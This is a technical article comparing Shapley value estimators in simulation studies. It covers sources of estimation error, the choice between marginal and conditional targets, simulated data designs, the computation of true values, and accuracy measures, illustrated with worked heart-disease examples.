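# Comparing Shapley value estimators in simulation studies: accuracy, computational cost and number of features

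## Shapley values and the three sources of estimation error

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose profit depends on which employees work that day. An employee's share is an average of the extra profit the company makes when that employee joins the others. In machine learning, a model's features take the place of the employees, and a single prediction takes the place of the profit. If a bank's model gives an applicant a default risk well above the average, Shapley values divide the excess among features such as income and age.

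The number of evaluations needed to compute Shapley values exactly doubles with every added feature. Software therefore estimates the values, except in special cases such as tree models, and Chen and colleagues count 24 distinct estimation algorithms. Researchers compare these algorithms in simulation studies. They create data for which they can work out the correct values, then measure each estimator's error and how much computation it needs. To interpret such a study, readers need to know exactly how the correct values are defined and what kinds of error an estimator can make.

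### The formula in two forms

Let a model $f$ take $d$ features, and let $x^*$ be the observation whose prediction we want to explain. A *coalition* $S$ is a subset of the features whose values we treat as known. The *value function* $v(S)$ gives the worth of a coalition, here the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known; some papers call it the contribution function. It equals the prediction $f(x^*)$ when every feature is known and the average prediction when none is. For any other coalition, it depends on how we fill in the unknown features. We draw them from their distribution regardless of the known features for marginal Shapley values, and from their distribution given the known features for conditional Shapley values.

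The Shapley value of feature $j$ is a weighted sum over all coalitions that leave $j$ out:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of $j$ to $S$, the change in the expected prediction when $j$ also becomes known. (This sense of "marginal" is unrelated to marginal Shapley values.) The weights add up to one, and each coalition size from 0 to $d-1$ gets an equal share, $1/d$. There are far more coalitions of middle size, so each of those gets a small weight. At $d=8$, the empty coalition has weight 1/8 and a coalition of three features has weight 1/280.

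The second form imagines the features becoming known one at a time, in random order. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) puts it in terms of players joining a coalition: if all joining orders are equally likely, a player's Shapley value is the expected marginal contribution on joining. Writing $P_j(\pi)$ for the features that come before $j$ in ordering $\pi$,

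$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_j(\pi)\cup\{j\})-v(P_j(\pi))\bigr].$$

The two forms agree because exactly $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!$ of the $d!$ orderings place the members of $S$, and nothing else, ahead of $j$.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values sum to $v(\text{all})-v(\text{none})$.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same value.
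- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

### A game with three features

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of heart disease, in per cent, from age (feature 1), blood pressure (2) and cholesterol (3). The average prediction is 10 and this patient's is 28, so there are 18 percentage points to divide among the three features. The eight coalitions have the following values.

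| Known features | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v(S)$ | 10 | 16 | 13 | 10 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 28 |

With $d=3$, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one feature and 1/3 for the coalition of the two others. Hence

$$\phi_1=\tfrac13(16-10)+\tfrac16(25-13)+\tfrac16(19-10)+\tfrac13(28-16)=9.5,$$
$$\phi_2=\tfrac13(13-10)+\tfrac16(25-16)+\tfrac16(16-10)+\tfrac13(28-19)=6.5,$$
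$$\phi_3=\tfrac13(10-10)+\tfrac16(19-16)+\tfrac16(16-13)+\tfrac13(28-25)=2.$$

The Shapley values sum to $9.5+6.5+2=18$, which equals $28-10$, as efficiency requires. Knowing only cholesterol leaves the expected risk at 10, but its Shapley value is two points because it adds three points when at least one other feature is known.

The orderings give the same answer.

| Ordering | Age | Blood pressure | Cholesterol |
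|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 9.5 | 6.5 | 2 |

Every row adds up to 18, because the contributions along an ordering climb step by step from $v(\text{none})$ to $v(\text{all})$.

### Why the cost doubles

Adding a feature doubles the number of coalitions, because each existing coalition can either include the new feature or leave it out. Eight features give 256 coalitions, or 254 without the empty and full coalitions, which are easy to evaluate. Twenty features give 1,048,576 coalitions.

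Each of these values is usually itself an average. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, explained 250 observations with eight features, using $K=250$ random draws of the unknown features per coalition. That took $254\times250\times250$, or 15,875,000, calls to the model for each method that used the full set of draws. The same design with twenty features would take about 65 billion. Olsen and colleagues stayed at eight features to keep the computing time manageable. Anyone using many more features has to set a budget $m$ of value-function evaluations and use only some of the coalitions.

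### Where the error comes from

An estimator can go wrong in its choice of coalitions, in the averaging for each coalition, and in its picture of how the features are distributed. Write $\hat v_K$ for the value function a method obtains from $K$ draws, and $\hat v_\infty$ for the one it would obtain from unlimited draws out of the same fitted distribution. Then the error of an estimate $\hat\phi$ splits exactly:

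$$\hat\phi-\phi(v)=\underbrace{\hat\phi-\phi(\hat v_K)}_{\text{coalition sampling}}+\underbrace{\phi(\hat v_K)-\phi(\hat v_\infty)}_{\text{integration}}+\underbrace{\phi(\hat v_\infty)-\phi(v)}_{\text{distribution}}.$$

**Coalition-sampling error** comes from evaluating only some of the $2^d$ coalitions. In the example, using only the first and last orderings gives 9, 7.5 and 1.5 instead of 9.5, 6.5 and 2. The estimates still sum to 18, so checking the sum does not reveal the error. The error shrinks as the number of samples grows. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) analyzes an estimator that takes the average value of sampled coalitions with feature $j$ and subtracts the average of those without it. The paper derives the variance as $\sigma_+^2/m_+ + \sigma_-^2/m_-$, where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the numbers of sampled coalitions with and without $j$, and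 $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are the variances of their values. Quadrupling both sample sizes therefore halves the typical error.

**Integration error** comes from averaging over a finite number of draws. If the predictions averaged to estimate $v(\{1\})$ have a standard deviation of 10, then $K=100$ independent draws give a standard error of 1, and 10,000 give 0.1. An error of $\varepsilon$ in $v(\{1\})$ changes the Shapley value for age by $\varepsilon/3$ and the other two by $-\varepsilon/6$ each, so the sum of the three is again unchanged.

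**Distribution error** comes from modelling the conditional distribution or conditional expectation incorrectly. If a method draws blood pressure and cholesterol from the wrong distribution, it might estimate $v(\{1\})$ as 19 when the true value is 16. The estimated Shapley values are then 10.5 for age, 6 for blood pressure and 1.5 for cholesterol, and taking more draws from the same wrong distribution does not correct them.

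*Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides this last kind into error from too little data and error from a wrong assumption, and gives a small example of each. In the first example, the model is $f=10x_2$ and the two features are independent, so feature 1's Shapley value should be 0. Only one of 100 observations has $x_1=5$, and its prediction happens to be 10. A method that estimates $v(\{1\})$ by averaging over observations with a matching $x_1$ uses only that observation, so it estimates $v(\{1\})$ as 10 instead of 0 and attributes half of the prediction to feature 1.

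Their other example has two features that carry the same information, $x_1=2x_2$, like a price in two currencies. The models $10x_1+x_2$ and $x_1+19x_2$ then give identical predictions. Assuming that the features are independent splits a prediction of 21 into 20 and 1 for the first model and into 2 and 19 for the second, whereas the conditional Shapley values are 10.5 and 10.5 for both. Whether this is an error depends on the target, because 20 and 1 is the correct answer for someone who wants marginal Shapley values.

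A similar ambiguity affects integration error. Software for marginal values commonly fills in the unknown features from a "background" set of $K$ rows. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, point out that changing the background distribution changes the value function, and so the target. A hundred background rows introduce integration error if they are treated as a sample from the training data, but not if those rows themselves define the target. Researchers have to choose between these definitions before their error figures can be interpreted.

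The split has theoretical uses too. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) considers a learned value function that is off by at most $\epsilon$ for every coalition and an estimate that averages over $R$ random orderings. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error for every player is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d/\delta)}{R}}+2\epsilon,$$

where $B$ bounds the size of a marginal contribution. The proof uses linearity to separate the Shapley values of the learned game from those of the leftover error. More orderings drive the first term towards zero and do nothing for the second, which is twice $\epsilon$ because a marginal contribution is a difference between two values.

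### Which methods address which error

People who design sampling estimators mainly try to reduce coalition-sampling error by drawing coalitions or orderings in ways that give a more accurate estimate from the same $m$ evaluations. KernelSHAP, which estimates the Shapley values from sampled coalitions by weighted least squares, has the same purpose.

The word "regression" also refers to a different group of methods, which estimate $v(S)$ directly. Separate regression fits one model per coalition to predict $f(x)$ from the known features, while surrogate regression fits a single model for all coalitions. Neither method uses random draws, so neither has integration error, and the size of the distribution error depends on how well the model fits.

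Tree algorithms use the structure of decision trees to sum over all coalitions without listing them, which removes coalition-sampling error. Among methods designed for one type of model, Chen and colleagues find only two that are unbiased for marginal Shapley values: LinearSHAP for linear models and Interventional TreeSHAP for trees.

Methods for estimating conditional expectations address distribution error by fitting models that range from a Gaussian distribution to a neural network. According to *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021), inaccurate conditional expectations can have a predominant effect on Shapley value estimates and lead to spurious interpretations.

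### Why the total is not enough

Most studies report one accuracy figure per method, such as the mean absolute difference between true and estimated values. This figure ranks the methods but doesn't show why one is less accurate than another. In the simplest simulation by Olsen and colleagues, with a linear model and independent features, the method that assumes independence was slightly less accurate than two others, even though its assumption was correct. Coalition sampling cannot be the reason, because every method used all 254 coalitions. Integration error from the 250 draws is a plausible cause, since one of the two more accurate methods was a linear surrogate regression, which uses no draws. But the other does use draws, so the total error is not enough to identify the cause. Repeating the run with a larger $K$ would help, because integration error shrinks with $K$ and distribution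 error does not. The components of the error can also have opposite signs and partly cancel, so removing one may increase the total.

Hwang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they reran one explanation method on an unchanged model. In their opening example, a refused loan application, the top three features in two runs were entirely different. The data set has 16 features, so there are 65,536 coalitions, of which their Kernel SHAP runs used at most 1,024, with 100 background rows. The seed meant to fix the choice of coalitions had no effect in that setting, so they do not attribute all the variation to the background rows. This difficulty does not arise on their data sets with eight or ten features, where 1,024 is enough to cover every coalition.

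A better remedy is to design the study so that some of the errors cannot affect the comparison. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, compared only ways of choosing coalitions. They computed each $v(S)$ once, from the true parameters of the simulated distribution, and had every strategy use the stored values, so any difference between strategies had to be coalition-sampling error. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, compared ways of estimating $v(S)$ instead. They evaluated all $2^d$ coalitions to avoid sampling variance, which limited them to data with few features.

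Designs like these depend on simulated data, because the true explanation is unknown for real data. If $d$ is small, researchers can still evaluate every coalition of a fitted value function on a real data set and use the result to measure coalition-sampling error. But they cannot measure distribution error, because they do not know the distribution that produced the data and so do not know the true $v(S)$ for a conditional target. When they simulate the features, for instance from a multivariate Gaussian, they know every conditional distribution and can compute the true values as precisely as computing time allows.

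## Choosing the target, the simulated data and the true values

True Shapley values depend on the value function, so researchers need to define $v(S)$ before they choose the features, the model and a way of computing the true values. The choice of $v(S)$ can change the results more than any difference between estimators.

### Three value functions

The common value functions all keep the known features at their observed values $x^*_S$. They differ in what happens to the unknown features, $\bar S$:

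$$v_{\text{base}}(S)=f(x^*_S,x'_{\bar S}),\qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x^*_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x^*_S\bigr].$$

The first is the single-baseline value function, which takes the unknown features from one fixed reference observation $x'$. It needs one model call and no averaging, but the result depends heavily on the reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the model $f=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature already has its observed value, so it receives 0 and the second receives 1. Even the coding of a variable can change the result. In an example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, which uses a baseline of all zeros, being male contributes 0 to the prediction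 if men are coded 0 and −10 if men are coded 1, although the model and the person are the same.

Marginal Shapley values are the average of single-baseline values over baselines drawn from the data distribution, so they do not depend on a single baseline. The usual version draws all the unknown features from the same row, which keeps the dependence among them. A less common version draws each one separately. If $f=x_2x_3$ and the two features are standard normal with correlation 0.9, then $v(\{1\})$ is 0.9 in the usual version and 0 in the other. Authors who write only that they "assume independence" do not specify which version they mean.

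The marginal and conditional versions are the same when the features are independent and generally differ otherwise. A simple example has two standard normal features with correlation 0.9, the model $f(x)=x_1$ and the observation $x^*=(1,1)$. If only feature 2 is known, the expected value of $x_1$ is 0 in the marginal version, which does not use the correlation, and 0.9 in the conditional version.

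| Known features | none | 1 | 2 | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal $v(S)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional $v(S)$ | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The marginal Shapley values are (1, 0). The conditional ones are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.9)=0.55,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.9-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.45.$$

A method that computes one target exactly therefore has an MAE of 0.45 against the other. For any observation, the gap is $0.45\,|x_2|$ for each feature, which averages 0.36 over the population. A larger budget or more draws will not reduce this gap.

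Published comparisons contain gaps of this kind. In *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) scored ordinary KernelSHAP, which samples the unknown features independently of the known ones, against conditional true values. This comparison is fair for their purpose, which was to show that ignoring dependence gives wrong conditional values. But the resulting MAE is not evidence that KernelSHAP estimates marginal values inaccurately.

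### The dispute over which target to explain

When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, they defined the value function as a conditional expectation and suggested the marginal expectation as a practical substitute. Researchers at first treated marginal Shapley values as an easy approximation to conditional ones, but several researchers later argued that the marginal values were the better target. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) credits this argument to *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, by Sundararajan and Najmi, and *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*, by Janzing and colleagues, both from 2020.

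They argue that Shapley values should be faithful to the model. In the example above, the model does not use feature 2, yet the conditional method gives it almost half the credit. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* describes a similar case with real data. Its mortality model does not use body mass index, but conditional Shapley values still give the index high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use. This is misleading for someone debugging the model. Marginal values can also be interpreted causally, as the effect of changing the model's inputs rather than changing the patient.

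Frye and colleagues object in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (2021) that marginal Shapley values depend on how the model behaves for combinations of features that never occur. In the two-feature example, the first feature has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.44 given $x_2=1$, so it is negative about 2 per cent of the time, but marginal sampling makes it negative half the time. This does no harm when $f=x_1$, but a flexible model will have been trained on hardly any such pairs, and its predictions for them may be arbitrary. Two models that give the same predictions on all realistic data can then have different marginal Shapley values. Olsen and colleagues also cite an argument by Covert and colleagues (2021) that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

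The Shapley axioms do not determine which version to use, because each version satisfies all of them for its own value function. Feature 2 is not a dummy in the conditional game, because it raises the expected prediction from 0 to 0.9 when it is the only known feature. Conditional values do violate a different axiom, which requires a feature absent from the model's formula to get zero, but that axiom is about the model, not the game.

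The remaining disagreement is about which question Shapley values should answer. Marginal values describe which inputs the function uses, while conditional values describe what each feature reveals about the prediction, including through other features. An auditor needs conditional values when a lender's model leaves out a protected characteristic but uses close substitutes for it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) takes its title from this choice. Other researchers use a causal graph to decide how correlated features should share the credit, but such a graph is rarely available. In a simulation study, either target is defensible if researchers state which one they use and score each estimator against the target it was built for. If they deliberately score an estimator against the other target, they can report the distance between the two sets of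 true values next to the errors, so that readers can see how much of an error comes only from the difference in definition.

### Simulating the features

Most studies begin with Gaussian features and one of two correlation structures. Olsen and colleagues used eight features and set the correlation between features $i$ and $j$ to $\rho^{|i-j|}$, with $\rho$ equal to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. Aas and colleagues gave every pair of features the same correlation, between 0 and 0.98, using three features and then ten.

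A given $\rho$ implies different dependence under $\rho^{|i-j|}$ than under equal correlation. Under $\rho^{|i-j|}$ with $\rho=0.5$, neighbouring features have correlation 0.5, but the first and eighth have correlation below 0.01. The average over all pairs is 0.21 for eight features and 0.09 for twenty. Adding features under this structure therefore weakens the average correlation, so an effect attributed to the number of features may be partly due to weaker correlation. Equal correlation keeps the average fixed, but each added feature makes the others easier to predict.

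The order of the features also matters under $\rho^{|i-j|}$. Olsen and colleagues placed their interactions between features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, which are among the most strongly correlated pairs. An interaction between features 1 and 8 would have posed a different problem because they are less strongly correlated.

Gaussian features also give an advantage to any estimator that fits a Gaussian distribution, since its assumption is then correct. To remove this advantage, Olsen and colleagues repeated their experiments with features from a multivariate Burr distribution, which is positive and skewed, with heavy tails and nonlinear dependence. Aas and colleagues used the generalized hyperbolic distribution, which has the form

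$$X=\mu+W\beta+\sqrt{W}\,U,$$

where $U$ is Gaussian and $W$ is a positive random number shared by all features. A large $W$ shifts every feature in the direction $\beta$ and spreads them all out, which produces skewness, heavy tails and dependence together. The conditional distributions of both families are known, so the true values remain computable.

The drawback is that raising the skewness parameter in Aas and colleagues' three-feature experiments also made the features more heavy-tailed, more correlated and more variable. The MAE of some methods fell, and they suggest that the larger variance may be the reason. These simultaneous changes make it hard to isolate the effect of skewness. Rescaling the features to unit variance at every setting would remove at least one competing explanation. In a third design, Aas and colleagues mixed two Gaussian clusters and moved them apart, so that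 one feature's value could reveal the cluster and therefore the likely values of the other features.

Data that mix numerical and categorical features are harder. Olsen and colleagues covered them only with real data sets, such as census records with 14 features, one of which has 41 categories, and ranked the methods by MSE_v, which needs no true Shapley values. Such data can still be simulated. If all the features are categorical, the integrals become sums over a table of probabilities, and eight features with three levels each have only 6,561 combinations. A researcher can choose any table, and so any dependence between the features, and compute every conditional expectation without sampling. The calculation stays manageable with one or two additional numerical features that are Gaussian within each cell.

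### Training data and the model to explain

The model to explain is usually one the researchers have fitted to simulated responses. Its true Shapley values depend on the fitted function $f$, not on the function that generated the responses, so even a poor model has exact Shapley values. In one experiment, Olsen and colleagues could compute true values for a random forest with a test error of 7.36, when the best possible was 1.

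The effect of training size is hard to isolate because a new training set means a new fitted model and so new true values. Olsen and colleagues used 1,000 training observations in their main experiments and repeated them with 100 and 5,000, and some with 20,000. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, except that the method that assumes independence did relatively better with 100 observations and worse with 5,000 or more. The MAE tended to fall as the training set grew, but they warn against comparing MAEs directly across training sizes because the true values differ. A cleaner design would fit $f$ once and vary only the number of observations available to the Shapley estimators. To reduce their reliance on a single training set, Aas and colleagues drew ten training sets of 2,000 observations, refitted the model each time and explained 100 new observations per set.

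The form of the model decides which errors a study can detect. Take a linear model $f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_jx_j$ and the marginal target. Adding feature $j$ to a coalition replaces its mean with its observed value, which changes the expected prediction by

$$v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)=\beta_j\bigl(x_j^*-\mathbb E[X_j]\bigr).$$

The change is the same for every coalition, so a single ordering gives the exact Shapley values. The same holds for any sum of one-feature functions. An estimator that averages marginal contributions therefore has no coalition-sampling error on an additive model with a marginal target, so comparing ways to sample coalitions there would be uninformative. The error returns when the model has interactions, or when the target is conditional and the features are dependent.

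Olsen and colleagues started with a linear model as a sanity check and made it harder in steps. They first added products of two features, then replaced the linear terms with cosines and added interactions of the form $x_jx_k+x_jx_k^2+x_kx_j^2$. At each step they fitted a model of the correct form. They then fitted a random forest and projection pursuit regression, which sums smooth functions of linear combinations of the features. Aas and colleagues generated data from a linear model and from a sum of step functions, and fitted boosted trees to the step-function data. In their ten-feature experiments, the tenth feature had no influence on the response. Including such a feature shows the effect of the choice of target, because its conditional Shapley values are generally not zero when it is correlated with the others. A study also needs more than one type of model, because regression-based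 estimators tend to do better when they have the same form as the model they explain.

### Computing the true values

**Enumeration with known conditional distributions** is the most general route for a conditional target. If the features are Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the unknown features given the known ones are Gaussian too, with

$$\mu_{\bar S|S}=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S^*-\mu_S),\qquad \Sigma_{\bar S|S}=\Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}.$$

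The procedure draws $K$ sets of unknown features from this distribution for each coalition, averages the predictions, and puts the averages into the Shapley formula. The covariance does not depend on $x^*$, so it needs computing only once per coalition.

Olsen and colleagues suggest $K=10{,}000$ for the true values, 40 times as many draws as they used for the estimators. That raises the number of calls to the model from 15.9 million to 635 million. They timed the calls at $K=250$ for several models, and multiplying those times by 40 gives approximately how long the calls for the true values would take.

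| Model | CPU time at $K=250$ | CPU time at $K=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear with two interactions | 3 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Projection pursuit regression | 30 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Additive, three cosine terms | 13 minutes | 9 hours |
| Additive with two interactions | 35 minutes | 23 hours |
| Random forest | 40 minutes | 27 hours |

With three features, Aas and colleagues could replace the random draws with numerical integration, but with ten they also had to use Monte Carlo.

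Marginal targets are simpler because, if the study defines the target by a fixed background set of $K$ rows, enumeration gives the exact Shapley values after about $K\cdot2^d$ model calls per observation. With 100 rows and 16 features, that is about 6.6 million calls.

**Closed forms** remove the need for draws. For a linear model, the marginal Shapley value is $\beta_j(x_j^*-\mathbb E[X_j])$, as the calculation above implies. Aas and colleagues derive the same formula for the conditional target when the features are independent. When the features are dependent, the formula no longer holds for the conditional target, but $v(S)$ is still the model's prediction with the unknown features set to their conditional means, so one model call per coalition is enough.

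The closed form also shows in advance how far apart the two targets are. For $f=x_1+x_2+x_3$ and standard normal features with a common correlation of 0.5, the conditional value of feature 1 is $\tfrac{13}{9}x_1-\tfrac29(x_2+x_3)$ and its marginal value is $x_1$. The average absolute difference is 0.31. This is essentially the linear three-feature design of Aas and colleagues, so even a perfect marginal estimator would have had an MAE of about 0.31 there.

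True Shapley values can also have closed forms for some nonlinear functions, if the researcher explains a known function instead of a fitted model. When $X_j$ is Gaussian with conditional mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the expectation of $\cos X_j$ is $e^{-s^2/2}\cos m$. Products and powers of Gaussian features also have known expectations. Every generating function in the main experiments of Olsen and colleagues is made of such terms, so explaining those functions directly would have given true values with no integration error. However, this approach is less realistic, because in practice people explain fitted models.

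**Exact tree algorithms** can handle more features because their running time depends on the number and size of the trees, not on $2^d$. But they are exact only for the value function built into the algorithm. One version of TreeSHAP computes marginal values over a reference data set, and another approximates conditional expectations from the training observations that went down each branch. In the experiments of Aas and colleagues, TreeSHAP's output was far from the true conditional values when the features were dependent, so it cannot be used as the true values for a conditional target. A benchmark that takes its true values from these algorithms also covers only tree models, and may favor estimators that use trees themselves.

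**Stored games** let many studies reuse the same model evaluations. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) evaluated every coalition for games with up to 16 players and saved the results in *shapiq*, a software package for Shapley values and interactions. A 16-player game takes 65,536 evaluations, and the stored values fit in about half a megabyte. The collection has 2,042 configurations, covering both explanations of predictions and other tasks such as valuing training data. Anyone can test a new sampling scheme on them without calling a model. Because the stored values define the target, tests on these games measure only coalition-sampling error.

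Above 16 players, Muschalik and colleagues use an exact tree algorithm or artificial games with a known solution. The artificial games are sums of unanimity games, in each of which a group $T$ earns an amount $c_T$ if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. By symmetry, the members share $c_T$ equally, so

$$\phi_j=\sum_{T\ni j}\frac{c_T}{|T|}.$$

If player 1 adds 4 alone and players 1, 2 and 3 add another 6 when all three are present, the 6 is split equally and the Shapley values are 6, 2 and 2. The calculation is just as easy for a game of this kind with a thousand players. But these games have no features or data distribution, and results on them carry over to real predictions only if the interactions are of similar size and order.

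### Checking the error in the true values

True values from Monte Carlo have an integration error of their own, and it can be estimated before the study starts. Suppose each $v(S)$ is the average of $K$ independent predictions with standard deviation $s$, drawn afresh for each coalition, and that the values of the empty and full coalitions are known. Squaring and adding the weights in the Shapley formula gives the standard error of each Shapley value:

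$$\text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt K}\cdot\frac{1}{d}\sqrt{2\left(\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{d-1}{k}^{-1}-1\right)}.$$

The mean absolute error is about 0.8 times this. For eight features and $s=1$, it is 0.011 with $K=250$ and 0.0017 with $K=10{,}000$. In real models $s$ varies between coalitions, and using the largest $s$ gives an upper bound.

A researcher can choose $K$ by solving the formula for it. In Aas and colleagues' ten-feature experiment with skewed features, the two best methods had MAEs of 0.199 and 0.236, a difference of 0.037. To keep the error in the true values to a tenth of that difference, a researcher would need about 1,200 draws per coalition if $s=1$, and about 11,000 if $s=3$.

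A direct check is to compute the true values twice with different random seeds. Half the mean absolute difference between the two runs estimates the error of their average, which is the better set of true values to use. A few dozen of the explained observations are enough for this check. If the estimated error is not well below the differences between methods, $K$ must be larger.

Noise in the true values makes every method look worse, especially the most accurate ones. If an estimator has a typical error of 0.03 and the true values have an independent typical error of 0.04, the measured error is 0.05, because the squared errors add. For an estimator with a typical error of 0.30, the measured error is still about 0.30. The noise therefore hides differences among accurate methods but has little effect on the ranking of inaccurate ones.

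An estimator can look more accurate than it is if it shares random draws with the calculation of the true values, for example because the same seed was set before both. Part of the error then cancels. Using separate seeds prevents this.

To find mistakes in the code, the researcher needs a case with a known answer, because running the calculation twice would repeat any mistake. One such case is a linear model with dependent features, where the Monte Carlo program should reproduce the closed form to within its standard error. The two-feature example is the smallest such test. A program for conditional values should return 0.55 and 0.45, and if it returns 1 and 0, it is computing marginal values.

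## Measuring accuracy and cost

Error measures can rank the same methods differently, so the choice of measure should depend on how people will use the explanations. An analyst who feeds Shapley values into a further calculation needs the size of each value to be accurate, while a bank that gives applicants the three main reasons for a refusal needs to identify the right three features.

### Errors in the size of the values

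The MAE over $N$ explained observations is

$$\text{MAE}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\bigl|\hat\phi_j(x_i)-\phi_j(x_i)\bigr|.$$

The mean absolute error (MAE) has the same units as the prediction, which makes it easy to interpret, but it does not show how the errors vary between observations. An MAE of 0.1 can mean an error of 0.1 for every observation, or an error of 1 for one in ten observations and none for the rest.

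Dividing by $d$ makes it hard to compare MAEs when a study varies the number of features. By the efficiency property, the Shapley values sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, however many features there are. If three features have positive values that sum to 18, their average value is 6. If 30 features have positive values with the same sum, it is 0.6. A useless estimator that returns zero for every feature therefore has an MAE of 6 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

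The MAE falls more slowly as $d$ grows when the Shapley values have both signs. For example, if $f=(x_1+\dots+x_d)/\sqrt d$ with independent standard normal features, the predictions have variance 1 at every $d$. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is $x_j/\sqrt d$, which has an average size of 0.28 for 8 features and 0.14 for 32. An estimator that is always 10 per cent off therefore has an MAE of 0.028 for 8 features and 0.014 for 32. Without the division by $\sqrt d$, the variance of the predictions would grow with $d$ and the MAE would stay at 0.08. Reporting the mean absolute true value next to the MAE lets readers tell these cases apart.

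The relative squared error, $\|\hat\phi-\phi\|_2^2/\|\phi\|_2^2$, removes the effect of scale. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) uses it as the main measure. An estimator that always returns zero has a score of 1 at any $d$, and a score of 0.01 means that the error vector is a tenth as long as the vector of true values. Features with large Shapley values dominate the score because of the squaring. In the heart-disease example, the true values are 9.5, 6.5 and 2, and two of the six orderings gave estimates of 9, 7.5 and 1.5. The relative squared error is only 0.011, although the estimate for cholesterol is off by a quarter.

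The measure becomes unstable when all the true values are close to zero. Dividing the absolute error by the distance between the prediction and the average prediction is even riskier. Olsen (2023) points out in *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations* that this ratio goes to infinity as the prediction approaches the average. A prediction can be close to the average even when features matter a great deal, because Shapley values of 5 and −5 sum to zero.

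### Errors in the ranking

Precision among the top $k$ is the share of the $k$ truly largest features that are also among the $k$ largest estimates. A stricter version scores 1 if the whole set is right and 0 otherwise. Both versions penalize a swap between two nearly equal features as heavily as a serious mistake. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier, 2025) therefore also uses the inclusion-exclusion error. Let $\phi_{(k)}$ be the $k$-th largest true value. The error is the smallest $\varepsilon\ge 0$ for which every selected feature has a true value of at least $\phi_{(k)}-\varepsilon$ and every omitted feature has a true value of at most $\phi_{(k)}+\varepsilon$.

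Kendall's tau compares the whole ranking. It is the number of feature pairs in the correct order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Swapping the two least important features lowers it as much as swapping the two most important. Pearson correlation uses the Shapley values but ignores shifts and changes of scale, which is why *OperatorSHAP* (2026) pairs it with the square root of the relative squared error. *DUPRE* (2025), which estimates the value of training data instead of features, reports correlation alongside the mean squared error.

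The following table scores three possible sets of estimates for the heart-disease example. Each set sums to the correct 18.

| Estimates | MAE | Relative squared error | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau | Top feature correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7.5, 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.011 | 0.98 | 1 | yes |
| 7.9, 8.1, 2 | 1.07 | 0.038 | 0.91 | 0.33 | no |
| 13, 7, −2 | 2.67 | 0.209 | 1.00 | 1 | yes |

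The last set has a perfect correlation and a perfect ranking, but it gives cholesterol the wrong sign. The middle set is much closer to the true values but ranks the wrong feature first. Its inclusion-exclusion error for $k=1$ is 3, the gap between age and blood pressure.

Studies also need to say whether they rank features by signed or absolute value. A feature with a Shapley value of −12 may be the most influential and still come last in a signed ranking. Kolpaczki and colleagues rank by signed value, while Hwang and colleagues rank by absolute value.

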